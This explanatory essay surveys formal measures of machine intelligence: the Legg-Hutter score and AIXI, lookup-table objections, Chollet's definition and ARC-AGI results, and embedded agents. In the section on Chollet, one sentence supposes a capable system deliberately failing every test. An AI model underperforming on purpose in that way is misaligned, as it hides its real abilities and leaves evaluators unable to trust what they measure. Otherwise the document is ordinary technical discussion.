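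Pareto optimality is a standard that does not weight environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal on any reference machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is too. Suppose a policy ρ does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some shared history. Some environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes ρ's. In that environment ρ does worse than π, which contradicts the assumption.

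### Why prediction is different

Changing the machine does much less harm to prediction. The invariance theorem states that if one machine can imitate another with an extra program of c bits, an object's Kolmogorov complexity is at most c bits higher on the first machine than on the second. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, it makes at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity in total errors. A worse machine therefore adds a limited number of errors, which hardly matter over millions of predictions.

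The same theorem guarantees little about the score. If imitating either machine on the other takes c bits, each environment's weight can change by a factor of up to 2ᶜ. An agent that scores 0.9 on one machine is therefore guaranteed only a score of at least 0.9/2ᶜ on the other, which is about 0.0009 when c = 10.

Predictors and agents also differ in what they can learn. A predictor sees the next bit regardless of what it predicted, so it can learn from its mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy accurately, but may never learn what rewards other policies would have produced. AIXI also discounts future rewards, so it has to start collecting rewards before it has explored much, and the bias in its prior can last forever.

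Extra exploration can remove this dependence on the machine. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, sometimes explores purely to gain information. In every environment in Leike and Hutter's class, the average gap between its value and the best value still available shrinks to zero, whichever machine supplies its prior. However, Leike and Hutter doubt that closing this gap is a good standard for an agent. To meet it, BayesExp has to try actions that it believes are very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, such as a pit it cannot leave, because doing nothing is then the best policy still available.

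### The search for a natural machine

The machines in these proofs look contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should regard them as unnatural. Finding a rule that excludes them is harder. One candidate rule starts from an ordinary machine and accepts another only if each can imitate the other with a short program.

This rule can exclude the indifference prior, whose machine needs 1,000 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine when the agent has a lifetime of 1,000 steps. The dogmatic prior is much harder to exclude. With ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only four extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary one needs a program long enough to describe π and ε, plus a constant. If π is "always press down", this description is very short. The heaven-and-hell machine needs only about seven bits to imitate the ordinary machine when ε = 0.01.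 The rule therefore excludes complicated dogmas but not simple ones. It also leaves the original problem unsolved, because somebody must still choose the ordinary machine first.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to find natural machines without choosing one in advance. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. In his example, s is a record of a million coin tosses. On a natural machine, the shortest program for s is almost certainly about a million bits long. A second, unnatural machine prints s when given the program "0", and runs any program that follows a "1" as the natural machine would. The second machine can imitate the natural one with one extra bit, but the natural one needs about a million bits to imitate the second.

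He turned this into a random walk. After a universal machine reads a random bit, it may respond differently to later input, which makes it in effect a different machine. The walk moves to that machine if it is still universal. If the walk settled into a stationary distribution, spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights for the machines. One could then average complexity over all machines instead of choosing one.

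Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. He built an endless chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which a walk at Mᵢ reaches the next machine in the chain with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. The chance of following the whole chain is

(1 − 1/2) · (1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/8) · … ≈ 0.289

A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has at least a 29% chance of never returning, so the chain cannot have a stationary distribution. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly emulates a slightly modified copy of itself.

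The walk does settle down when restricted to certain smaller sets of machines, but Müller argues that no such set can be the natural one. Take any set that works and rename the outputs of all its machines in the same way, for example by swapping 0s and 1s. The renamed set works equally well, and for some renamings it differs from the original and gives different probabilities. Physicists face a similar choice when they encode the state of a gas as a string, since they could list the positions or the velocities first. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, but his theorems cover only his own method, and the wider conclusion rests on the renaming argument.

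### Should simple environments count for more?

Hibbard also questions whether short programs should have more weight at all. In Solomonoff's theory, programs are possible answers, and Occam's razor favours short ones. The Legg-Hutter score instead uses programs as questions for the agent, and longer programs can be harder questions, which arguably should count for more.

The total weight is finite and there are infinitely many environments, so the weights must shrink towards zero whichever machine the tester chooses. A finite number of environments therefore determines all but a tiny part of the score. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) similarly complains that environments with a complexity of at most 100 almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex. The figure of 100 depends on the machine, since the indifference machine for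 200 steps has no programs that short, but every machine has some finite limit with this effect.

Giving every environment equal weight does not solve the problem either. Hibbard considers environments with a limited number of states, in which the agent can never return to an earlier state. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1. For every environment in which pressing up in a certain state earns a reward of 1, there is another that is identical except that the reward for this press is 0. The agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches that state, and it can never return to use what it learned there. With equal weights, the two rewards average 1/2, and the same holds for every other action, so every agent scores exactly 1/2 on average. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all optimisation methods perform equally well on average over all finite problems.

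A useful score therefore has to favour environments where the past helps predict the future. Hibbard proposes writing environments in an ordinary programming language and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum stops one very short program from dominating. He would also include arithmetic on numerical observations and actions, because similar actions would then often have similar results, as in the physical world. This makes the definition depend partly on the designer's idea of the physical world.

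*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* argues that "simplicity" is a vague term that people interpret very differently, and that there is no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely. Kolmogorov complexity makes the term precise only after someone has chosen a reference machine, so Leike and Hutter's results strengthen this objection.

The paper describes the score as a Bayesian criterion, which averages results using a chosen set of probabilities. Two well-known alternatives need no probabilities. Maximin rates a choice by its worst case. Minimax regret rates a choice by the furthest it could fall short of the best possible result.

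Neither worst-case reward nor worst-case regret can rank agents over all computable environments. One environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent has the same worst-case reward. Regret is the gap between an agent's expected reward and the highest expected reward possible in that environment. Suppose an agent has two buttons and receives no reward and a blank observation after each press. There are over a million possible sequences of 20 presses, so the agent must produce at least one of them with a probability below one in a million. Some environment gives a reward of 1 only for that sequence, so the agent's regret there is more than 0.999999. Longer sequences bring its regret arbitrarily close to 1. This is true of every agent, including AIXI.

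The paper would probably object to the set of environments instead. It suggests that intelligence is largely the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities, one that neither assumes too much nor ignores credible information. By this standard, an agent that took every computable environment seriously would be making a mistake. But the paper concedes that "realistic" is also vague, so it offers no formula to replace Υ.

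### Letting the environments vote

Alexander avoids numerical weights by comparing two agents by election. Agents and environments are deterministic, and each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. Alexander defends ignoring the margin by pointing out that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 gives an equivalent environment.

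There are infinitely many voters, so one cannot simply count votes. Alexander uses an ultrafilter, which is a rule that says which sets of environments are large enough to win. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- Any set that contains a winning set also wins.
- The overlap of two winning sets also wins.
- For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others wins, but never both.

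Under these conditions, for any two agents, either one is more intelligent than the other or they are equally intelligent. And if A is more intelligent than B, and B is more intelligent than C, then A is more intelligent than C.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with finitely many voters and at least three options, any voting rule that meets a few reasonable conditions gives all the power to one voter. If environments vote on which agents are more intelligent, one environment would then decide every comparison. This would be a poor test, because an agent that only plays back a fixed list of actions can match any given agent in a single environment. With infinitely many environments, some ultrafilters give no single environment this power.

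With this method, one can prove results about teams. Suppose a team of A and B acts as A if the first observation is an even number and as B if it is odd. Alexander proves that if A beats A′ and B beats B′, the team of A and B beats the team of A′ and B′. An average can violate this rule, as in the following example, where even and odd environments have equal weight.

| Agent | Even environments | Odd environments | Average |
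|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A′ and B′ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Team of A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Team of A′ and B′ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Alexander's voting rule avoids this result but has serious drawbacks. Either the even environments or the odd ones are a winning set. If the even ones are, nothing an agent does in the odd ones can affect its rank, and in this example A would lose to A′ despite having a higher average. An ultrafilter without a dictator also ignores any finite set of environments, whereas a finite set determines almost all of the Legg-Hutter score.

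The method does not remove the arbitrary choice either, because two ultrafilters can rank the same agents differently. Logicians have proved that nobody can give an explicit example of an ultrafilter without a dictator. Alexander accepts this and sees it as partly vindicating scholars who think intelligence cannot be defined.

### Choosing a machine and testing it

In 2011, Legg and Veness took a more practical approach by choosing one simple machine and checking whether the resulting scores made sense. They called their estimate of the Legg-Hutter score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They recognised that their choice of machine would favour some skills. A machine based on Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that can be described briefly using lists. A complex machine could imitate the real world but would be much harder to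 build.

Legg and Veness chose the programming language BF partly because random strings of its symbols make valid programs. A BF program moves along a tape of cells, changes the numbers in them, reads input, writes output and runs loops. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program read the agent's past actions from the input, and the first two symbols it wrote became the reward and the observation.

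To draw an environment, they generated random symbols until one marked the end of the program. They discarded programs that contained no instruction to read or write, and those that ran for more than 1,000 steps in any cycle. They also sampled more heavily from the groups of programs in which an agent's rewards varied most, and corrected for this when averaging. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs in each test, but MC-AIXI needed too much computation to be tested on that many.

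Almost 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found that programs with fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, while many with about 30 seemed incomprehensible. So in this test, the simplest environments did not completely dominate the score.

Legg and Veness compared different agents and also tested different settings for MC-AIXI. Its score rose consistently as it searched through more possible futures. A longer memory seemed to help only up to a point, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

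They then changed the number of symbols on the tape, the number of cells used for observations, the order of reward and observation, and the computing limit. None of these changes made a qualitative difference to the results. Legg and Veness offered this as a partial answer to Hibbard, and added that BF was the only machine they had tried. The evidence is encouraging but narrow, because every variant was a version of BF. Legg and Veness suggested repeating the test on a machine with three registers instead of a tape.

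Legg and Veness cite an experiment that shows how much the choice of environments can matter. Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people and a basic Q-learning program in small artificial worlds with three, six or nine states, and the people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspected that the simple random patterns in these worlds suited algorithms better than people.

Leike and Hutter later adopted one idea from the AIQ test. They consider a symmetric prior a natural choice, and under such a prior an agent that acts at random scores 1/2 on their scale from 0 to 1. But their results undermine Legg and Veness's claim that a very powerful agent such as AIXI would score highly on any machine if it could first practise on sample environments. Practice would probably help AIXI on the heaven-and-hell machine, because a few trials would show that its usual first action earns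 nothing. But it would not help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, which follows only the policy π as long as it expects that policy to earn a reward above ε.

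## A look-up table with a near-perfect score

On any reference machine, an agent's Legg-Hutter score depends only on what it does, not on how it decides what to do. The philosopher Ned Block attacked definitions of this kind in 1981. He imagined a machine built for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and has to tell whether the partner is a person. The machine's programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. At each turn, the machine looks up a stored conversation that starts the same way as the current one and types the next line. This machine could pass the test, but Block argued that all the intelligence it displays is that of its programmers.

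Legg and Hutter accept that the same challenge applies to their score, as it does to any test based only on behaviour. Block's machine would be far too large to build, but a table with a high Legg-Hutter score can be much smaller.

### How small the table can be

Leike and Hutter prove that for any agent and any margin, however small, some computable agent scores within that margin of it. The computable agent in their proof copies the other agent's first k actions from a look-up table and repeats one fixed action from then on.

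Suppose the reward at step t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The steps after step k then have a combined weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so two agents that act alike for the first k steps differ in value by at most 2⁻ᵏ in any environment. The same limit applies to their scores. A look-up table of AIXI's first ten actions therefore comes within 1/1,024, or about 0.001, of AIXI's score.

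The table needs an entry for every sequence of percepts that AIXI might have received. In Leike and Hutter's version the agent moves first, so the first action needs one entry. If there are four possible percepts, the second action needs four entries, the third needs sixteen, and so on up to the tenth:

1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525

If the agent has only two actions, each entry is a single bit and the whole table takes up about 44 kilobytes.

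No program can compute AIXI's actions in general, but a program can contain this table. There are finitely many ways to fill in its 349,525 entries, and one of them matches AIXI. No program can produce the right table for every k, because that program would compute AIXI. Nor can any program recognise the right table for every k, because another program could then use it to check each possible table until it found the right one.

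Anyone building such a table today would have to copy a weaker agent. One candidate is MC-AIXI, the approximation of AIXI that scored highest in Legg and Veness's trials. A programmer could fix its random numbers in advance, run it on all 349,525 histories and store its choices. The table would score within 0.001 of this version of MC-AIXI without planning.

The table is small only because the discounting is steep. If each step counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, a table must cover 135 steps to come within 0.001 of the agent's score. That takes about 6 × 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Under Legg and Hutter's 2007 limit on total reward, the reward an agent expects after step k shrinks towards zero as k grows, so a long enough table can still come arbitrarily close to the agent's score, but the length required varies from agent to agent.

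From step eleven on, the small table repeats one action, which barely affects its score. A tester interested in longer tasks could fix this by discounting rewards more slowly, but Block's objection would apply equally to a longer table.

### Working out an answer and having been given it

Legg and Hutter answer Block from their functional view of intelligence. They "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. They give a similar reply to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything. In their view, understanding matters only to the extent that it measurably affects performance.

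This is a good reply for someone who needs a job done and already has the table, but it is less satisfying as an account of intelligence because it credits the table with the work of whoever filled it in. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) considers an engineer who solves an intelligence-test puzzle and writes the solution as a program. He argues that the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof, since only the engineer can go on to solve a different puzzle.

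Similarly, if the tester cares about an eleventh step, MC-AIXI keeps planning and the table does not. But for the first ten steps they are the same policy, and Υ depends only on the policy, so no choice of weights can distinguish them there. A definition that distinguishes them has to depend on something besides behaviour, such as the size of the program, the computation it uses or the information it started with.

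David Dowe, a computer scientist, suggested a requirement of the first kind. Legg and Hutter report that he wanted to extend the Turing test by requiring the machine to have a compressed representation of its subject, which would rule out look-up tables. A 10,000-bit learning program might meet this requirement, but a 349,525-bit table that does the same thing would not.

### Definitions that count computation

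The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources", meaning that the system has finite capacity, must respond in real time and has to accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. The look-up table that copies AIXI does not qualify, because someone supplied all its answers in advance and it has nothing left to adapt. AIXI, the top agent on the Legg-Hutter scale, does not qualify either, because it has unlimited time and memory. Wang's definition does not give a number to the agents that do qualify.

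Legg and Hutter consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If the limits are unavoidable in reality, every agent already has them and the definition doesn't need to mention them. If they are avoidable, a new kind of computer might make unbelievably powerful machines possible, and it would be odd to deny that they were intelligent. They also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller.

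The rat is a persuasive example against dividing ability by brain size, but the claim that limits are superfluous is weaker. Every real agent has limits, yet Υ ranks agents as if none did, and no computer can run the agent at the top. Legg and Hutter do regard efficiency as a key goal for AI research, and they point out that Υ already measures how quickly an agent learns from data. But this does not help with the look-up table, which copies everything MC-AIXI does, including how quickly it learns.

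José Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring Universal Intelligence*, designed a test that takes time into account. It builds on Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test, in which people continue sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j (answer: m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (answer: g) has a complexity of 12. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so the C-Test uses a time-limited version from the mathematician Leonid Levin:

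Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }

By this measure, a 40-bit program that runs for 2⁵ steps is simpler than a 20-bit program that runs for 2³⁰ steps, because the first counts as 45 bits and the second as 50.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use a variant of Levin's measure to select interactive environments. They require rewards to be balanced, so that an agent acting at random has an expected total reward of zero, and they exclude environments in which the agent's actions stop affecting its rewards. The test gets harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly. They call it an "anytime" test because the tester can stop it at any moment, although a longer test gives a more reliable score. The experiment in which people did no better than Q-learning used a simplified version of this test.

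The time limit in the complexity measure applies to the environments, not the agent. Under a real clock, an agent that thinks slowly completes fewer rounds, but a look-up table answers quickly enough to avoid this. The main obstacle for a table is the length of the test, because a table that covers thousands of steps would be impossibly large.

Ben Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) includes a measure that counts the agent's own effort. In simplified form, it is

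Σ w(μ, g) · V(π, μ, g) / Q

The sum runs over environments μ and goals g, each pair with a weight w. V is how well the agent achieves the goal, and Q is the computing effort it uses. An agent that achieves 0.9 with 1,000 units of effort contributes 0.0009 to the sum, while one that achieves 0.45 with 100 units contributes 0.0045. The second agent is half as successful but scores five times as high. An agent that always presses the same button might achieve only 0.1, but if it uses a single unit of effort, it contributes 0.1, more than either of the others.

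If Q counts only the operations that an agent performs while acting, the measure also wrongly ranks the table far above MC-AIXI. The two perform almost equally well, but the table uses hardly any operations. To reverse the ranking, Q would have to include the table's storage or the computation needed to fill it in.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet counts information instead of computation. He argues that developers can give a program skill at a task without making it intelligent, by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. In one of his examples, a program stores a dense sample of the situations in a video game, with a suitable move for each. In a new situation, it plays the move stored for the most similar one in its sample. With enough data it can play any video game well, but it fails in situations unlike those it has stored.

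Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In his formal version, the system first practises a task, receiving a score for each response and some feedback. It then produces a "skill program", which has to handle a series of test situations without further help from the system. A program that plays chess is a skill program, and only the system that learned to produce it can be intelligent in his sense.

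Let S be the shortest program that does well enough in the test, R the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice, and A₀ the system before practice. K(S | A₀) is the length of the shortest program that outputs S if it can consult A₀ for free. Chollet defines the difficulty of generalising, G, as the share of S that one would still have to supply after being given both R and A₀:

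G = K(S | R, A₀) / K(S)

For example, suppose a point at −0.75 on a line has the label "false" and a point at 0.15 has the label "true". The short rule "true if above 0" fits both, but it fails if a point at −0.1 turns out to be true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets the new point right. The shortest program that fits past data can therefore lack something needed for future data. If R already does well enough in the test, G is 0.

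The system's priors, P, are the share of S that it had before practice:

P = [K(S) − K(S | A₀)] / K(S)

Its experience, E, is the relevant and new information that it received during practice. If Aₜ is the system at step t and dₜ is the data it receives then,

E = Σ [K(S | Aₜ) − K(S | Aₜ, dₜ)] / K(S)

The system's intelligence is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · G / (P + E)

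Here θ is the required level of skill and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it. The sum runs over the courses of practice C that bring the system to this level, each with its probability Pr(C). In words, intelligence is the rate at which a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills at valuable tasks that require it to adapt.

Suppose S is 1,000 bits long, G is 0.6, and two learners each start with 100 relevant bits, so P is 0.1. One learner takes in the other 900 bits the first time it sees them, so its E is 0.9 and its ratio G / (P + E) is 0.6. The other retains nothing the first time and learns all 900 bits from a repeat. Those bits count twice, so its E is 1.8 and its ratio is about 0.32. Extra repeats would not lower the first learner's ratio, because they contain nothing new to it.

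If a table of answers to one known task, like the one in Block's machine, contains S, a 10-bit instruction may be enough to extract it. P is then 0.99, E is 0 and G is at most 0.01, so the ratio is at most about 0.01. Chollet intends this result. A system that can perform well from the outset scores poorly because it faces almost no difficulty in generalising.

The table copied from MC-AIXI is a harder case for Chollet's definition. A short program can produce the table by running MC-AIXI on every history, so anything the table helps to describe can be described almost as briefly with MC-AIXI. The table's priors about any task can therefore exceed MC-AIXI's by only a few bits, and generalising can be only slightly less difficult for it. If both keep their whole history, the table's total of priors and experience, P + E, is also at most slightly higher. Its rating over the first ten steps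 is therefore at least about as high as MC-AIXI's. The formula counts only information relevant to the task, and a table of a general learner's reactions contains little more of this than the learner does. Chollet's definition therefore doesn't distinguish a general learner from a stored copy of its behaviour, although it does distinguish learning the answers from having them in advance. A penalty for size, as in Dowe's proposal, would distinguish the learner from the copy.

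Chollet's definition also still depends on an external score. He assumes that the system aims to produce highly skilled programs, but he does not try to explain why it would. A capable system that deliberately failed every test would get no credit, just as the reward-avoider gets none under Υ.

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all computable tasks. People can quickly find a route through a small set of points that is close to the shortest, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule. He concludes that human intelligence is specialised and that a useful measure should give weight to tasks that matter to humans. A tester could then ignore most of the environments in Υ, but the measure would be biased towards humans.

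He does not claim to have found the one true definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker doubts that efficient learning is all we intuitively mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence.

### The ARC-AGI benchmarks

Like Υ, Chollet's formula cannot be computed, so his paper also introduced a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task gives about three examples, each pairing a small coloured grid with the grid that results from it. The solver has to infer the rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, and apply it to a new grid. It has three attempts to get every cell right.

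The benchmark limits the quantities in the formula without measuring them. The small number of examples limits experience. The tasks rely only on assumptions that people seem to be born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes, so that humans and machines can start with similar priors. The corpus had 400 training tasks and 600 test tasks, and Chollet kept 200 of the test tasks private so that developers could not build in the answers. Three people with high IQs worked on the tasks separately, and each task was solved by at least one of them. In 2019 Chollet knew of no machine learning method that seemed able to approach the test.

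*PotARCin* (2026) reports that AI models had nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1 by September 2026. On its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, the winning score on the private tasks rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Yi-Chia Chen's winning system ran without internet access.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with turn-based games that have no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

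The results depend heavily on what the model retains. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it saves. An alternative set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning.

| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in the standard set-up, at 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for the older GPT-5.6. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by building a larger agent system around it.

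Chollet's formula helps explain these gaps. A system that discards what it has learned has to learn it again, and the repeated information counts as new experience. The same model with and without its memory therefore counts as two systems, and a tester has to decide which to rate.

### High scores and heavy computation

GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% cost about $19,000 to achieve. Chollet's formula has no term for this expense, though he mentions computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that one could add. Under the current formula, a system that tries a million rules before answering rates as highly as one that finds the rule immediately, if both start with the same knowledge and learn from the same examples.

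ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now plots scores against cost per task and describes efficiency as part of true intelligence. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than 1,000-fold in efficiency, and took this as support for Chollet's definition. But the survey compared performance with cost, whereas Chollet's formula measures information, so the finding better supports a measure like Goertzel's.

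Dividing success by cost causes the same problem here as in Goertzel's measure. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program without neural networks that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test tasks for $0.000035 per task. That is about 3,800 solved tasks per dollar. A system that solved every task for a cent each would solve only 100 per dollar, although most people would call it more intelligent.

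Cost is also unstable. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort. Maximum effort cost less because the model solved the games in fewer moves. Hardware requirements are also falling. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with one graphics processor in nine hours. A definition that divided by cost would give the same system a different rating each year, contrary to Legg and Hutter's requirement that a definition not need revision when technology changes.

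Prior knowledge is a bigger obstacle to reading these scores as measurements of intelligence as Chollet defines it. He wrote in 2019 that such a test should not compare systems whose priors go well beyond the ones it assumes. Language models learn from vast amounts of text before they see their first puzzle, and nobody has measured P or G for them. Vakde avoided this problem in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* by training a small neural network from scratch on the puzzles alone. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that if one excludes language models and methods that use large amounts of artificial training data, the benchmark is still far from solved as a test of learning from little data.

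Heavy computation is poor evidence that someone gave a system its answers. A look-up table needs little computation to answer, whereas a system that explores an unfamiliar game and works out its rules needs a great deal. Changing the task is a more direct way to check whether the answers were supplied. *PotARCin* tests whether a model that has inferred the rule of an ARC task can also use it in closely related applications. A model that had only stored the original answer would fail, just as the ten-step table fails at step eleven.

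## An agent that is part of its environment

Legg and Hutter's formalism treats the agent and the environment as separate machines that only exchange symbols, so nothing that happens in the environment can change the agent. In practice, a look-up table and a planning program both run on a computer that can break.

### A machine that ruins its own computer

Suppose the greenhouse machine can water the plants with a hose or with an overhead mister. The mister earns a reward of 1 per day and the hose earns 0.9, but the mister also wets the computer that controls the machine. From the next day on, the computer can only output "do nothing", which earns 0. Rewards on successive days are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

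AIXI plans by averaging over the percepts it might receive and taking the maximum over the actions it might choose:

max over a₁, average over e₁, max over a₂, average over e₂, …

Here a₁ and e₁ are the next action and percept. The formula takes every later maximum on the assumption that AIXI will still be there to pick the best action. If AIXI knows exactly how the plants respond to each kind of watering, it expects the mister to earn 1 every day.

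| Plan | Value that AIXI calculates | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Use the mister every day | 1 | 1/2 |
| Use the hose every day | 0.9 | 0.9 |

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating him.

AIXI has no hypothesis in which its own computation changes. Each hypothesis predicts percepts from past percepts and actions, but does not model what produces the actions. The hypotheses are also computable and AIXI is not, so none of them describes a world that contains a working AIXI. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings.

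AIXI does have hypotheses in which the valves stop responding to its actions once the mister has run. These predict the same loss, so AIXI would use the hose if it gave them enough weight. But its actions have always worked so far, so it has little reason to give these hypotheses that much weight. A tester can likewise represent the damage in an ordinary environment by making the environment stop responding to the agent's actions once the damage occurs.

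This method fails if the damage is partial. Suppose the water flips one bit in the machine's program. What happens next depends on the altered program, but an ordinary environment receives only the agent's actions, so it cannot compute what the altered program would do.

### Choosing a program and letting the world run it

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) warn that an agent may take great risks if it does not recognise that something could alter its computer or memory. They replace the separate agent with a program that the world runs, and reach their formula in three steps.

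1. The program gets a fixed amount of time and memory at each step. It outputs an action and the program that will run next, so it can rewrite itself. If it runs out of time, a default output takes effect.
2. The program's choice of successor becomes only a proposal. The world determines which program actually runs next, so a leak or a technician can change it. Separate actions and observations are no longer necessary, because the world can read and write the program's memory directly.
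3. The world also does the computing. The time limit disappears, because the world now determines how much computation the program gets.

Step 1 combines Legg and Hutter's measure with an idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposed looking for the best program that a given computer can run.

Let π₁ be the program that the designer installs, and let πₜ be whatever the world has turned it into by step t. The value of a history is then

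V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

The sum runs over every possible πₜ. ρ gives the probability of each one, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The best program is the π₁ of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁). Orseau and Ring limit the length because the best program might otherwise be infinitely long. The limit applies only to the program at installation, which may grow afterwards.

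The only choice in this formula is that of π₁. The formula has no maximum over later actions and instead averages over what the world does. The hose therefore ranks higher, because a program that uses it has a value of 0.9, while one that uses the mister has a value of 1/2. Orseau and Ring remark that only the programmers exercise genuine choice, and even they are part of the world.

The reward signal is also gone. The utility u depends on the state of the world, because πₜ can include the whole environment from the second step on. The program need not contain u in any form. In one of Orseau and Ring's examples, the world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and the utility is 1 while the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart,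 so the best program may have to learn to avoid them.

The designer still has to supply ρ, u, the weights γ and the limit l. Orseau and Ring suggest that ρ might be a universal prior adjusted with everything people know about the real world, but admit they "greatly lack insight" into it. The choice has a large effect. For example, if no gliders ever arrive, a heart made of a two-by-two block of live cells gets the highest possible value because it survives forever without doing anything.

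If an environment can read the agent's program, the rewards it gives can depend on that program. For any agent, there is then an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Orseau and Ring conclude that no reward-seeking agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all such environments.

A program that predicts the effects of its own computing has to reason about itself. Orseau and Ring's definition avoids this problem by selecting the program with the best results, whether or not it reasons about itself, but anyone writing such a program still faces the problem. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a simple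 approach lets an agent put off an important task for ever, because the agent may reason that its successor will do the task, and the successor can reason the same way.

### Which worlds should count?

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, an article on LessWrong, lists five problems with the Legg-Hutter score, including that the agent has unlimited computing power, cannot be damaged, and has a goal about its percepts instead of the world. Another is that once a general utility function replaces reward, a very simple agent is optimal for some goals, as with the block in the Game of Life.

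The fifth concerns measurement. Natural selection produced human intelligence with limited computing resources, so the article argues that limited resources must be enough to measure intelligence. But the universal prior includes worlds that would take an absurdly long time to simulate.

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* says that Orseau and Ring propose solutions to the problems of unlimited computing and invulnerability, but that their framework is too general unless something constrains ρ. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the framework makes very few assumptions and are "not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence".

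To fix this, the article starts from a tentative model D of how the world works. D might describe only the machine that will run the agent, without specifying the input it receives. The evaluator restricts the universal prior to worlds that follow D for the first t steps. After that, anything may happen in these worlds, including the machine breaking. The agent is a property Q of the world at step t, such as the program in the machine's memory, and its score is the expected utility given Q.

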